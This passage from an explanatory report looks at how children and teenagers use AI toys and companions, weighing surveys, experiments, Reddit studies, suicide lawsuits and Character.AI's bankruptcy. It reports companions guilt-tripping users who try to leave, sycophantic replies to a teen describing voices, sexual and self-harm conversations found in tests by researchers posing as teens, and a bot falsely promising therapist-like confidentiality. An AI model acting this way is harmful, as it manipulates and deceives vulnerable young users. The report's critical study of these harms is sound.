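A toy that works well would frustrate children less and might give a sad child a kinder answer. It would also remove some of the current limits on how much children use these toys. In Kanda's first school trial, children may have lost interest so quickly because their expectations were disappointed. They might keep using a toy that meets them for much longer.

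Some critics object to AI toys even when they work as intended. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) argues that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", and that AI toys often break this rule. In The Republic's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, Dana Suskind, a paediatric surgeon who studies early development, says that a child has to invent both sides of a conversation with an ordinary toy, whereas an AI toy answers "instantly, smoothly, and often better than a human would". She thinks this could plausibly undercut creativity, but accepts that nobody yet knows the consequences.

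How much a toy takes over a child's pretend play depends on what it says. If a child hands it an imaginary present, it could reply, "Thank you! What's inside?" and let the child decide. It could also say that the box contains a golden crown and describe the kingdom the crown came from. A capable model can do either, so designers could favour replies that leave the inventing to the child, and researchers could count how many ideas in a game come from the child and how many from the toy.

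Goodacre's concern about comfort becomes harder to resolve as the toys improve. Gabbo's answer to the sad three-year-old was obviously bad, and a parent watching would probably have stepped in. If the toy had answered kindly, the child might have felt better and had less reason to tell anyone else. That could be harmless if the child was just bored that afternoon, but if something at nursery had upset the child, an adult would need to know.

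## What draws adolescents to AI companions, and who relies on them most?

Most teenagers who try an AI companion do so for fun or out of curiosity, and few spend more time with it than with their friends. Warm language is part of the appeal. In an experiment, when a chatbot said it cared, 11- to 15-year-olds rated it as more human and emotionally closer than one that said it had no feelings. Children who are lonely or anxious, or who get along less well with their families, seem more drawn to this kind of support, but it is unclear whether loneliness leads to heavy use or results from it.

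### How many use one?

The most widely quoted figures come from a survey of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, which Common Sense Media commissioned in spring 2025. Of these teenagers, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% did so every day (Robb and Mann, 2025, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*).

These figures are high partly because the definition was broad. The survey described AI companions as being "like digital friends or characters" and named Character.AI and Replika as examples. But it also counted ChatGPT and Claude if teenagers used them as companions, which could include chatting about their interests. A 14-year-old who once discussed football with ChatGPT could reasonably have answered yes. Only 33% of the teenagers used AI companions for social interaction or relationships, including practising conversation (18%), emotional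 support (12%), role-play (12%), friendship (9%) and romance or flirting (8%).

Surveys that ask narrower questions report lower figures. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% used chatbots, but only 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports a Pew finding that 9% of teenagers had used Character.AI.

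Some newer surveys include younger children. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The share ranged from 29% among 9- to 12-year-olds to 48% among 16- and 17-year-olds. More than a third of those who had these conversations had them less than once a month.

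Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a separate survey of 1,211 children, in which 36% of nine-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. The survey counts the two together, so its figures include children who used a chatbot only for schoolwork. Children and Screens, an organisation that advises families on digital media, cites research with a much lower figure, 9% of eight- and nine-year-olds. The small difference in age can hardly explain that gap, so the two studies probably measured use differently.

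The largest survey outside the United States is by Gallup and covers more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, while about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated their relationship with it as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

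| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Safety Institute | US, age 13 | Ever used a chatbot or companion | 73% |
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion, broadly defined | 72% |
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | Uses one for social interaction or relationships | 33% |
| Gault, on Gallup | 16 countries, 15–22 | Has used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media | US, 9–17 | Ever discussed feelings or problems with AI | about 32% |
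| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17 | Ever had casual conversations with a chatbot | 16% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17 | Ever got emotional support or advice from one | 12% |
| Engadget, on Pew | US teenagers | Has used Character.AI | 9% |

The 32% of all children equals 37% of the 86% who used AI. Percentages depend on the group they are calculated from, so headline figures of three-quarters and about an eighth can both be right. News reports sometimes make the figures harder to compare by combining different uses. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that four in five teenagers use chatbots for those two purposes, but this figure doesn't show how many use them for emotional support.

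### Why teenagers say they use them

Robb and Mann asked the 758 teenagers who had used AI companions to choose up to three reasons for using them. Entertainment (30%) and curiosity about the technology (28%) were the most common, followed by advice (18%), constant availability (17%) and not being judged (14%). Twelve percent said they could tell a companion things they would not tell friends or family, and fewer than one in ten said a companion helped them feel less lonely.

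Four in five of these users spent more time with friends than with AI companions. Only 6% spent more time with AI companions, which is about 4% of all the teenagers surveyed. A third had at some point chosen an AI companion over a person to discuss something important or serious, though about half of that third had done so only once or twice. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 67% considered conversations with AI companions less satisfying than those with friends, but this figure is less useful because the question also went to the 28% who had never used an AI companion.

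In the 2026 survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, 5% said they would go to a chatbot first to talk about their feelings, compared with 56% who would go to a trusted adult and 32% to a friend. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% would go to a chatbot first, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever or never did. Of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI, a quarter said they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people did.

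### Does it matter how the chatbot talks?

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested the effect of a chatbot's language separately from its other features, which surveys of existing products cannot do. The participants were 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15. Each parent and child read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. The researchers generated both conversations with the language model GPT-4.5 and matched them closely in length.

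One chatbot used a relational style, calling the student brave and saying, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other used a transparent style, with lines such as "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting." Both encouraged the student to speak to the group again. After each conversation, the children rated the chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Children's rating | Relational | Transparent | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
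|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 | 0.7 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 | 0.6 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 | 0.4 |
| Can be trusted | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 | 0.3 |

The last column gives the effect size, Cohen's *d*. For closeness, the standard deviations were 1.30 and 1.31, so *d* is 0.79 ÷ 1.305 ≈ 0.6, a medium effect. The effect on trust was about half as large.

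Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found both styles similarly helpful, because the difference was not significant in an analysis that adjusted for background characteristics such as age (p = 0.082). However, the gap in the raw ratings was larger for helpfulness than for trust, where the adjusted difference was significant. The standard deviation of the difference between a child's two helpfulness ratings cannot exceed 1.04 + 1.14 = 2.18, the sum of their separate standard deviations. Even in that worst case, and with the smallest sample in these analyses, chance would typically produce an average gap of only

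2.18 ÷ √276 ≈ 0.13

The observed gap of 0.41 is about three times that, so a simple comparison of each child's two ratings would have been significant. The adjustment therefore produced the null result. A safer conclusion is that the children found both chatbots helpful, and perhaps found the relational one somewhat more helpful.

The transparent chatbot was also stiffer in tone. It never said "I", mentioned what research shows and talked about "many students" instead of the student in the conversation. Some children may have disliked this tone and not minded the reminder that AI has no feelings. Kim and colleagues accept that such cues are hard to separate. A third chatbot, as warm as the other one but open about being a machine, would have helped to separate them.

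The children also read a chatbot's conversation with another student instead of talking to the chatbot themselves. A high closeness score therefore means that the chatbot seemed emotionally close to them, which is weaker than feeling close to it. In a real conversation, the relational chatbot might become more appealing if it remembered the child's problems, or its constant praise might become tiresome. The single question about trust did not separate social trust from competence trust.

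### Who preferred the relational chatbot

After reading both conversations, the children and parents said which chatbot they would prefer for the child. Among those who expressed a view, 67% of children chose the relational one, 14% chose the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Parents were more cautious, but 53% still chose the relational chatbot, while 29% chose the transparent one. These percentages leave out 27 children who did not want to chat with either.

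Children who preferred the relational chatbot tended to have poorer family relationships and more anxiety and stress than those who preferred the transparent one. On scales where 50 is the average for a reference population and the standard deviation is 10, parents' ratings of family relationships averaged 46.6 for the first group and 51.9 for the second. The children's own reports averaged 51.3 and 44.9 for anxiety, and 55.8 and 51.6 for stress. Children who preferred the relational chatbot also had poorer relationships with other children than those who liked both chatbots equally.

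These are differences between groups of mostly ordinary children. An average of 46.6 is only slightly below normal, and the children's preferences accounted for about 5% of the variation in family relationships. Only about 35 children preferred the transparent chatbot, so comparisons with that group are uncertain. Children who preferred the relational style reported somewhat more social isolation, but no difference between any two groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Parent-reported depressive symptoms did not differ significantly.

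Boys rated the relational chatbot higher than girls did on all five qualities, while ratings of the transparent chatbot did not differ by sex. The families in the sample probably knew more about AI than most, since the parents had joined through an online research platform and 58% of the children had used a companion app such as Character.AI, Replika or Chai.

### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

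*Social compensation* is the idea that people who lack satisfying relationships use technology to make up for them. On this account, a lonely 14-year-old talks to a chatbot because nobody at school will listen. The preference for the relational style among children with poorer relationships fits this account.

A competing explanation is that heavy use itself increases isolation. Children and Screens quotes the psychologist Anne Maheux, who describes an "anxiety/avoidance feedback loop". A socially anxious teenager talks to a chatbot instead of people and misses the experiences that would reduce the anxiety. The anxiety then gets worse, which makes the chatbot more attractive.

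Both accounts predict that heavy users will be lonelier, and surveys find this. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. That measure of use includes homework and search summaries, so it is a crude test of either account. In the Gallup survey, which covered companionship specifically, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey could not determine the direction of causation either.

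The accounts predict different changes over time. Suppose two children are equally lonely in September, but only one talks to an AI companion every evening. If heavy use causes isolation, that child should on average be lonelier than the other by June. If children use companions only to compensate for loneliness they already feel, the conversations should not make the child lonelier and might even help. This account also predicts that, of two children who use a companion equally in September, the lonelier one will be using it more by June.

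Maheux's loop implies that both predictions could come true. Some evidence supports the first half of the loop. Kim and colleagues cite research in which anxiety and depression at age 13 predicted stronger social and escapist reasons for using technology later, and these reasons can in turn increase dependence on AI. This does not show the second half, that dependence then isolates users. A randomised experiment that got some heavy users to cut down would be a better test of that.

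### When teenagers say they cannot stop

Surveys provide little information about the small group of adolescents whose use has become a problem. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts on a Reddit forum about Character.AI, an app on which users talk to fictional characters and create their own. The posts were written between January 2023 and April 2025 by users who appeared, from what they wrote, to be 13 to 17 years old.

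Because the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach", the counts show which problems teenagers describe when they worry about their use, but not how common those problems are.

These teenagers gave different reasons for starting than those in the Common Sense Media survey did. Coping with stress or distress came up in 39 posts, loneliness in 24 and mental health support in 13. Only 10 mentioned creativity, and eight mentioned boredom or entertainment. One teenager started after a breakup, and others created characters to act as the caring father or mother they felt they lacked. People who write about a problem may remember its beginnings as more serious than they seemed at the time.

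The teenagers' use often grew over time. One had visited the site only occasionally until they became depressed, and another reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, nearly 13 hours a day. Some gave up drawing, neglected friends or lost sleep. Namvarpour and colleagues prefer the word "overreliance", but they compared the posts with six signs that psychologists use to recognise behavioural addiction.

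| Sign | Meaning | Most common form in the posts | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Use clashes with other goals | Frustration at being unable to cut down | 60 |
| Salience | It dominates thoughts and feelings | Attachment to a character | 43 |
| Withdrawal | Distress without it | Anger or sadness when an update changed the app | 22 |
| Relapse | Returning after quitting | Deleting the app and reinstalling it | 15 |
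| Tolerance | Needing more over time | Casual use that became serious | 13 |
| Mood modification | Using it to feel better | Seeking comfort when low or anxious | 13 |

The evidence is much stronger for conflict than for some other signs. Only five posts described thinking about the characters after quitting, and another five described needing more use to get the same satisfaction. A teenager who is upset because the company deleted a favourite character is not necessarily in withdrawal. Most posters contributed a single post, so the analysis cannot show that any one teenager showed all six signs.

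Teenagers described two main routes to quitting or cutting back. Many realised by themselves that the app was harming them, and in 36 posts they asked other users how to quit. Others were influenced by outside changes. New friendships, relationships or priorities reduced use in 18 posts, and stricter content filters made the app dull in 17. One teenager said the urge faded after spending more time with friends, which fits social compensation. The rival account fits another teenager, who had stopped replying to the friend who recommended the app.

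Teenagers can be unable to stop using a chatbot without being attached to a companion. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), another study of Reddit discussions, distinguishes escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", though it was not limited to teenagers. A 15-year-old who stays up until 3 a.m. to find out how an adventure ends may be hooked on the story and care little about the character telling it.

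In a larger analysis, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) examined 3,930 Reddit posts that software had judged likely to come from teenagers. The posts described both benefits and problems. One user gained the confidence to tell a crush about their feelings by practising romantic conversations with a chatbot. Another tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and found this less awkward than trying them with a person. But one user had a panic attack on waking to find the site down, and others sometimes could not remember whether something had happened in a chat or in ordinary life.

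The title refers to three things that can make such a relationship feel mutual: the companion answers at once, remembers earlier conversations and seems to be somebody with feelings of its own. Knowing that a companion is artificial does not always prevent attachment, since teenagers who knew this could still feel guilt and grief.

### Chatbots that make it hard to leave

Some companions also act as if they mind being left. One user in the larger Reddit analysis said a character became upset when told the user would be away for a while. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing the chatbot was not real.

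De Freitas and colleagues audited how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye and found that some use guilt or pleading to keep the person talking. This makes it less likely that the Reddit users were describing a problem with only one character. But the participants were adults, so the audit does not show how often teenagers receive such messages or whether they stay longer because of them.

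Some teenagers may find these tactics harder to resist. Kim and colleagues point out that adolescents with poorer relationships and more distress may seek more support from AI companions, which would expose them to the tactics more often. A plea to stay might also work better on someone who already feels responsible for the character. Researchers could test this by giving teenagers either a plain goodbye or a pleading one and recording how long they stayed. An ethics committee might reasonably refuse to allow the pleading version for teenagers who are already struggling to stop using AI companions.

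## Does reliance on an AI companion harm young people?

Chatbots have given dangerous replies to users who seemed to be distressed teenagers, and several families blame a chatbot for the death of a child. None of the lawsuits described below has produced a verdict on whether the chatbot was responsible. The best measurements of the effects of everyday use come from adults. A single conversation can relieve loneliness for a while. Heavy use over a year is associated with slightly lower wellbeing, but this may be because unhappy people use companions more.

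### The deaths and the lawsuits

The first case to attract wide attention was that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024. He had formed an intense bond with a Character.AI chatbot he had named after a character in *Game of Thrones*. Stanford University's *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* summarises his mother's lawsuit, which alleges that he became increasingly preoccupied with the chatbot and that it started abusive and sexual conversations with him.

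Other families later sued too. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that in January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the court filings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the Florida case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the dispute.

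Families have also sued OpenAI, which markets ChatGPT as an assistant. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide, first used ChatGPT for homework and later as a confidant, according to his parents' complaint. They allege that it validated his most self-destructive thoughts. They also allege that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denies that its product was responsible for his death.

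| Young person | Chatbot | What the family alleges | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Character.AI | Abusive and sexual conversations, and growing preoccupation | Settled |
| Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT | Validation of self-destructive thoughts | Pending |
| Lacey, 17 | ChatGPT | Deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide | Pending |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT | Dark philosophical conversations and no effective response to suicidal thoughts | Pending |

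Mathias Habib, who lived in Lebanon and died in April 2026, had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). His father told KQED that the conversations had persuaded his son that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

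A judge in San Francisco is handling 33 of the lawsuits against OpenAI together. In July 2026 the families' lawyers told the court they expected the number to reach 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Many of these cases concern adults. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes a summary of eight of the earliest cases, and only two of those, Raine and Lacey, involved minors.

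Much of the legal argument is about whether a chatbot is a product or a service. The San Francisco Focal reports that product liability law sets a stricter standard and that OpenAI argues ChatGPT is a service. The classification may decide whether the company has to pay, but it would not establish whether a conversation caused a death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably depend on whether it did.

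### What a death can prove

Chat records document what a teenager told a chatbot and how it replied, but not what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently or the teenager had never used it. A teenager may turn to a chatbot because they are already in danger.

Counting deaths among users would not settle the matter either. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year for reasons unconnected with chatbots. A service with 2.1 million teenage users would then expect

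2,100,000 × 5 ÷ 100,000 = 105

such deaths a year, and some of those teenagers would have talked to a chatbot shortly before. Their families would find the conversations afterwards, even if the conversations had made no difference.

Chance alone would typically move the yearly total up or down by about √105, or ten deaths. If chatbots contributed to ten more deaths a year, the increase would therefore be hard to distinguish from normal variation. The individual records matter because they may be the only evidence of a rare but severe failure.

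The cases also involve different problems. Sewell Setzer's mother describes a bond that took over her son's life, which would be over-attachment. A less affectionate companion might have helped in that case. The Habib complaint is mostly about what the chatbot wrote to a boy in distress, which could harm even a user who felt no attachment to it. The more obvious remedy there would be a better response to suicidal thoughts.

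### What became of Character.AI

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021, and it became one of the most popular companion apps among teenagers. Claypool (2026), in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, says the company advertised "AI that feels alive" before the first wrongful-death suit. He puts average daily use as high as 93 minutes.

In October 2025 the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters and introduce a new age-checking system. Lawyers for the families doubted how well this would work. Nolan reports that they also worried about young users who depended on a character and would suddenly lose it. Children who owned a Moxie robot had faced a similar loss when its maker closed.

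Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale. These included years of private conversations. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that state attorneys general said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, and that 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale.

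A Justice Department official asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on which data the company could sell and on what terms. Character.AI replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

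In early December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and it plans to keep the service running. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that no under-18 users' accounts or associated data will go to the buyer. The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

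That promise removes the most obvious danger, but the announcement does not mention people who wrote their messages as children and have since turned 18. Someone who confided in a character at 16, in 2024, now has an adult's account. The buyer will also get the company's AI models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, had urged the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company built these models, because they may have been built from data the company had no right to collect.

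Jones also reports that when consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot, it posed as a therapist and wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A child who believed this would have misjudged both the company and the character. This kind of harm does not depend on whether the conversations made the child feel better or worse.

### Researchers who posed as teenagers

In 2025 researchers at Common Sense Media, with help from two Stanford psychiatrists, posed as teenagers and talked to chatbots on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. Stanford University reports that the researchers easily drew the chatbots into inappropriate conversations about sex, self-harm, violence, drugs and racial stereotypes.

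In one test, a researcher playing a teenage girl told a chatbot that she was hearing voices and thinking of going out into the middle of the woods. The chatbot answered, "Sounds like an adventure! Let’s see where the road takes us." A friend would probably have asked about the voices, but the chatbot went along with the trip, as it might have in a role-play game.

Nina Vasan, one of the psychiatrists, blames this partly on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give users the answers they prefer. A chatbot that follows the user's lead may change the subject when the user does, even if the user has just said something alarming. She was also struck by how quickly some chatbots became abusive or sexually explicit, although their terms of service allowed only adult users.

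Stanford University's account gives examples but no failure rate. Vasan thinks the failures appeared too quickly to be rare, which is plausible, but the testers were looking for them. To measure the rate, researchers could write a fixed set of messages, send each one many times in new conversations, and have people score every reply without knowing which product wrote it. They would also need to test long conversations, since safeguards can weaken as a chat goes on.

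De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to depression, anxiety and thoughts of self-harm. Like the tests of AI toys, these audits show that a product can fail a young person in crisis, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Why lonely users are weak evidence of harm

The surveys of young people found more loneliness among heavier users, but loneliness may lead them to use a chatbot. Researchers call it reverse causation when the supposed effect is the cause.

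In a hypothetical school with 1,000 pupils, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely pupils start using an AI companion, and one in eight of the others do. The companion has no effect on anybody's loneliness.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a companion | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Do not use one | 100 | 700 | 12.5% |

Companion users in this school are four times as likely to be lonely as other pupils, even though the companion had no effect on their loneliness. If it had relieved the loneliness of 20 of the 100 lonely users, 40% of users would still be lonely, more than three times the rate among other pupils. A newspaper reporting the survey could easily mistake that benefit for harm.

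Something like this probably happens in real schools, since Kim and colleagues found that children with poorer family relationships and more anxiety preferred the more affectionate chatbot. Surveying the same pupils again a year later only partly solves the problem. If a girl's best friend moves away between the two surveys, for example, she may both become lonelier and use an AI companion more.

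### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult American users of Character.AI, aged 18 to 90, and reached 439 of them again after about a year. They measured how much the chatbots were part of a person's daily life (intensity), whether the person used them for company, and how much the person confided in them.

The table gives results in standard deviations. The first column of figures shows how strongly heavier use at the start was associated with lower wellbeing a year later, through continued heavy use. The other two columns show associations at the time of the second survey.

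| Type of use | Later wellbeing, through continued use | Time spent with people in person | Remaining link with wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.02 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| Confiding | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

All the figures in the first two columns are statistically significant, but those in the first are tiny. The survey's life satisfaction question had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so a difference of 0.03 standard deviations would be about a twentieth of a point. Heavier use at the start also had no significant direct link with later wellbeing once the team had accounted for wellbeing at the start and use at the end.

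Zhang and colleagues conclude that the link between use and wellbeing was mainly explained by people spending less time with others. Their own figures suggest a smaller role. They estimate this route by multiplying the link between intensity and time in person by the link between time in person and wellbeing:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

On these estimates, less time with people accounts for under a third of the association. The remaining link of −0.06 is not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but this does not show that it is zero.

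The order of events is also uncertain. The team asked about time with other people only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and wellbeing. Users may have neglected their friends for the chatbot or turned to it after losing touch with them, and either would produce the same figures.

Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return. Those who returned had lower wellbeing at the start and had used the chatbots less intensively than those who dropped out. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but could adjust only for those they had measured.

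The study gives better evidence about how people come to use chatbots for companionship. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots at the second survey, the number who described the relationship partly in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots heavily at the start also tended to use them more for companionship later, whatever their original reason for using them. A teenager who downloads an app out of curiosity might also come to use it for companionship, though teenagers could be more or less likely than adults to do so.

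But in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier analysis by much of the same team, people who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher wellbeing overall. Only those who used it for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used it a lot. Hours of use may therefore be a poor warning sign, since writing an adventure story differs from looking for comfort.

A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. An average of −0.03 could arise if nine users in ten were unaffected and the tenth lost 0.3 standard deviations. Averages alone don't show whether this happened or whether every user lost a little. Zhang and colleagues call for research into who benefits and who withdraws from other people.

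### When chance decides who gets a chatbot

Randomised experiments avoid reverse causation, because lonely people cannot choose which group they join. The experiments De Freitas reviews had adult participants and were mostly short.

| Comparison | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion or other activities, such as watching YouTube | Up to a week | The companion relieved loneliness more, but only temporarily |
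| AI companion or a randomly chosen person, by text | Daily messages | The person reduced loneliness more |
| AI companion or word games | 21 days | No overall effect on loneliness or human relationships |
| Different kinds of chatbot use | Four weeks | Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent |

De Freitas and his colleagues ran the first experiment. The companion apparently helped because it made people feel heard. People felt less lonely after each day's conversation, but the benefit did not build up over the week. Someone who felt better every evening would therefore be about as lonely as before by the next afternoon, which could be a reason to keep using the app.

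The comparison with a human peer suggests that people can offer something a supportive chatbot cannot, such as an introduction to other friends. De Freitas points out that the human partners had met briefly face to face, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier chats. A companion with a good memory might have done better, although it still could not have introduced anyone to other people.

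The 21-day trial, which had 183 participants, found no overall effect and found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against the idea that AI companions are addictive for everyone, but it does not rule out problems for the small minority who, like the teenagers on Reddit, describe being unable to stop.

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran the four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less with real people and showed more emotional dependence. Claypool takes this as a sign that reliance on companions can worsen isolation. However, participants chose how much time to spend, so this result is a correlation even though it comes from an experiment, and lonely people may have chatted for longer. De Freitas also notes that the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether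 people would have been better off without the chatbot.

He raises the same objection to a twelve-month study by Folk and Dunn, which examined whether using AI for companionship predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later use. He considers these two studies the strongest evidence that AI companions might replace human contact, but still calls for more rigorous work.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports on three successive surveys of students only a little older than schoolchildren. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social situations later, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. A chatbot might comfort students now while letting them avoid the situations they fear, which would explain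 both patterns. The researchers tried to separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people, but the more demanding statistical model this required did not work, so they do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

Character.AI's limits on minors made it possible to study how companions affect teenagers without assigning anyone to use one. Users aged 17 lost open-ended chats in late 2025, while users aged 18 kept them, and the two groups are otherwise very similar. If heavy use causes loneliness, the 17-year-olds should have become less lonely than the 18-year-olds over the following months. If the characters comforted them, the 17-year-olds should have become lonelier, at least at first. Many 17-year-olds may have lied about their age or moved to another app, which would shrink any difference, but researchers could have asked about that.

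### The case for benefit

The best argument for AI companions is that some young people have nobody else to talk to, so a chatbot may not be taking the place of a friend. Claypool cites a survey of 1,000 young people by Internet Matters, a London charity. Of those who used AI companions, 12% said they did so because they had no one else to speak to. Among vulnerable children, such as those with disabilities or special educational needs, the figure was 23%.

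Lonely users may also gain the most. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion users reported higher wellbeing, and the link was strongest among the loneliest. This too is a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that companions generally make lonely people worse off, unless the lonely people who felt worse had stopped using them.

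According to De Freitas, 30 of 1,006 surveyed students who used Replika said without prompting that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. A student cannot know what would have happened without the app, and students who came to harm would be less likely to answer the survey. But it would be inconsistent to dismiss these accounts while accepting the accounts of harm in the families' lawsuits.

Claypool replies that loneliness is useful because it prompts people to look for company, much as hunger prompts them to eat, so a chatbot that soothes the feeling may leave them just as isolated. This may be true of a child who would otherwise have phoned a friend, but it is less convincing for one who has tried to make friends all term and been rebuffed, since that child has already looked for company.

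Another possible benefit is practice in conversation, which some teenagers described in the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed. Vasan objects that chatbots offer "frictionless" relationships. A companion that always agrees can help a teenager find the words to ask someone out, but it gives no practice in being turned down. An experiment could measure whether the skill carries over, for instance by having classmates rate the teenagers' real conversations before and after a month of practice.

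### What psychiatrists and researchers advise

The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, which represents more than 11,000 psychiatrists, tells parents in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that AI companions "are not safe tools for children". It urges them to consider strongly whether to restrict or remove access, and to discourage teenagers who are not yet mature enough from using companions. It advises even closer supervision of teenagers with depression or other mental health problems.

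The Academy gives several reasons. Companions tend to agree with users, even when an idea is unhealthy or unsafe. Some introduce romantic or sexual topics. Young people who prefer a companion to their friends may become more isolated and miss the chance to learn to handle disagreement and tension. The tests with simulated teenagers directly support the first two reasons. The effect on social skills is a reasonable worry, but the adult studies of loneliness and wellbeing did not measure how children learn to handle disagreement.

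Public Citizen's Claypool goes further than the Academy, calling companions unsafe and defective as substitutes for human relationships, especially for children and adolescents. He relies heavily on the deaths and the results of the four-week trial, which cannot show how common serious harm is.

Some researchers draw more limited conclusions from the same literature. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of studies on chatbots and wellbeing, reports that dependence on chatbots and their use in place of people have been documented in some groups of users, but that these effects have not yet been measured in the population as a whole. De Freitas thinks attachment to a companion can be beneficial, and would rather remove particular features, such as appeals to guilt and poor responses in a crisis, than try to prevent attachment.

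These positions conflict less than they seem to. Doctors can advise parents against companions without proof that they harm the average teenager, because a rare failure can be fatal and most teenagers lose little by giving up an app they use for fun. That reasoning is sound for a child who has friends and a parent to turn to, but weaker for one who uses a companion because they have nobody else. A parent who takes the app away from such a child would also need to help them find someone to talk to.

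## What can design and law do about over-attachment?

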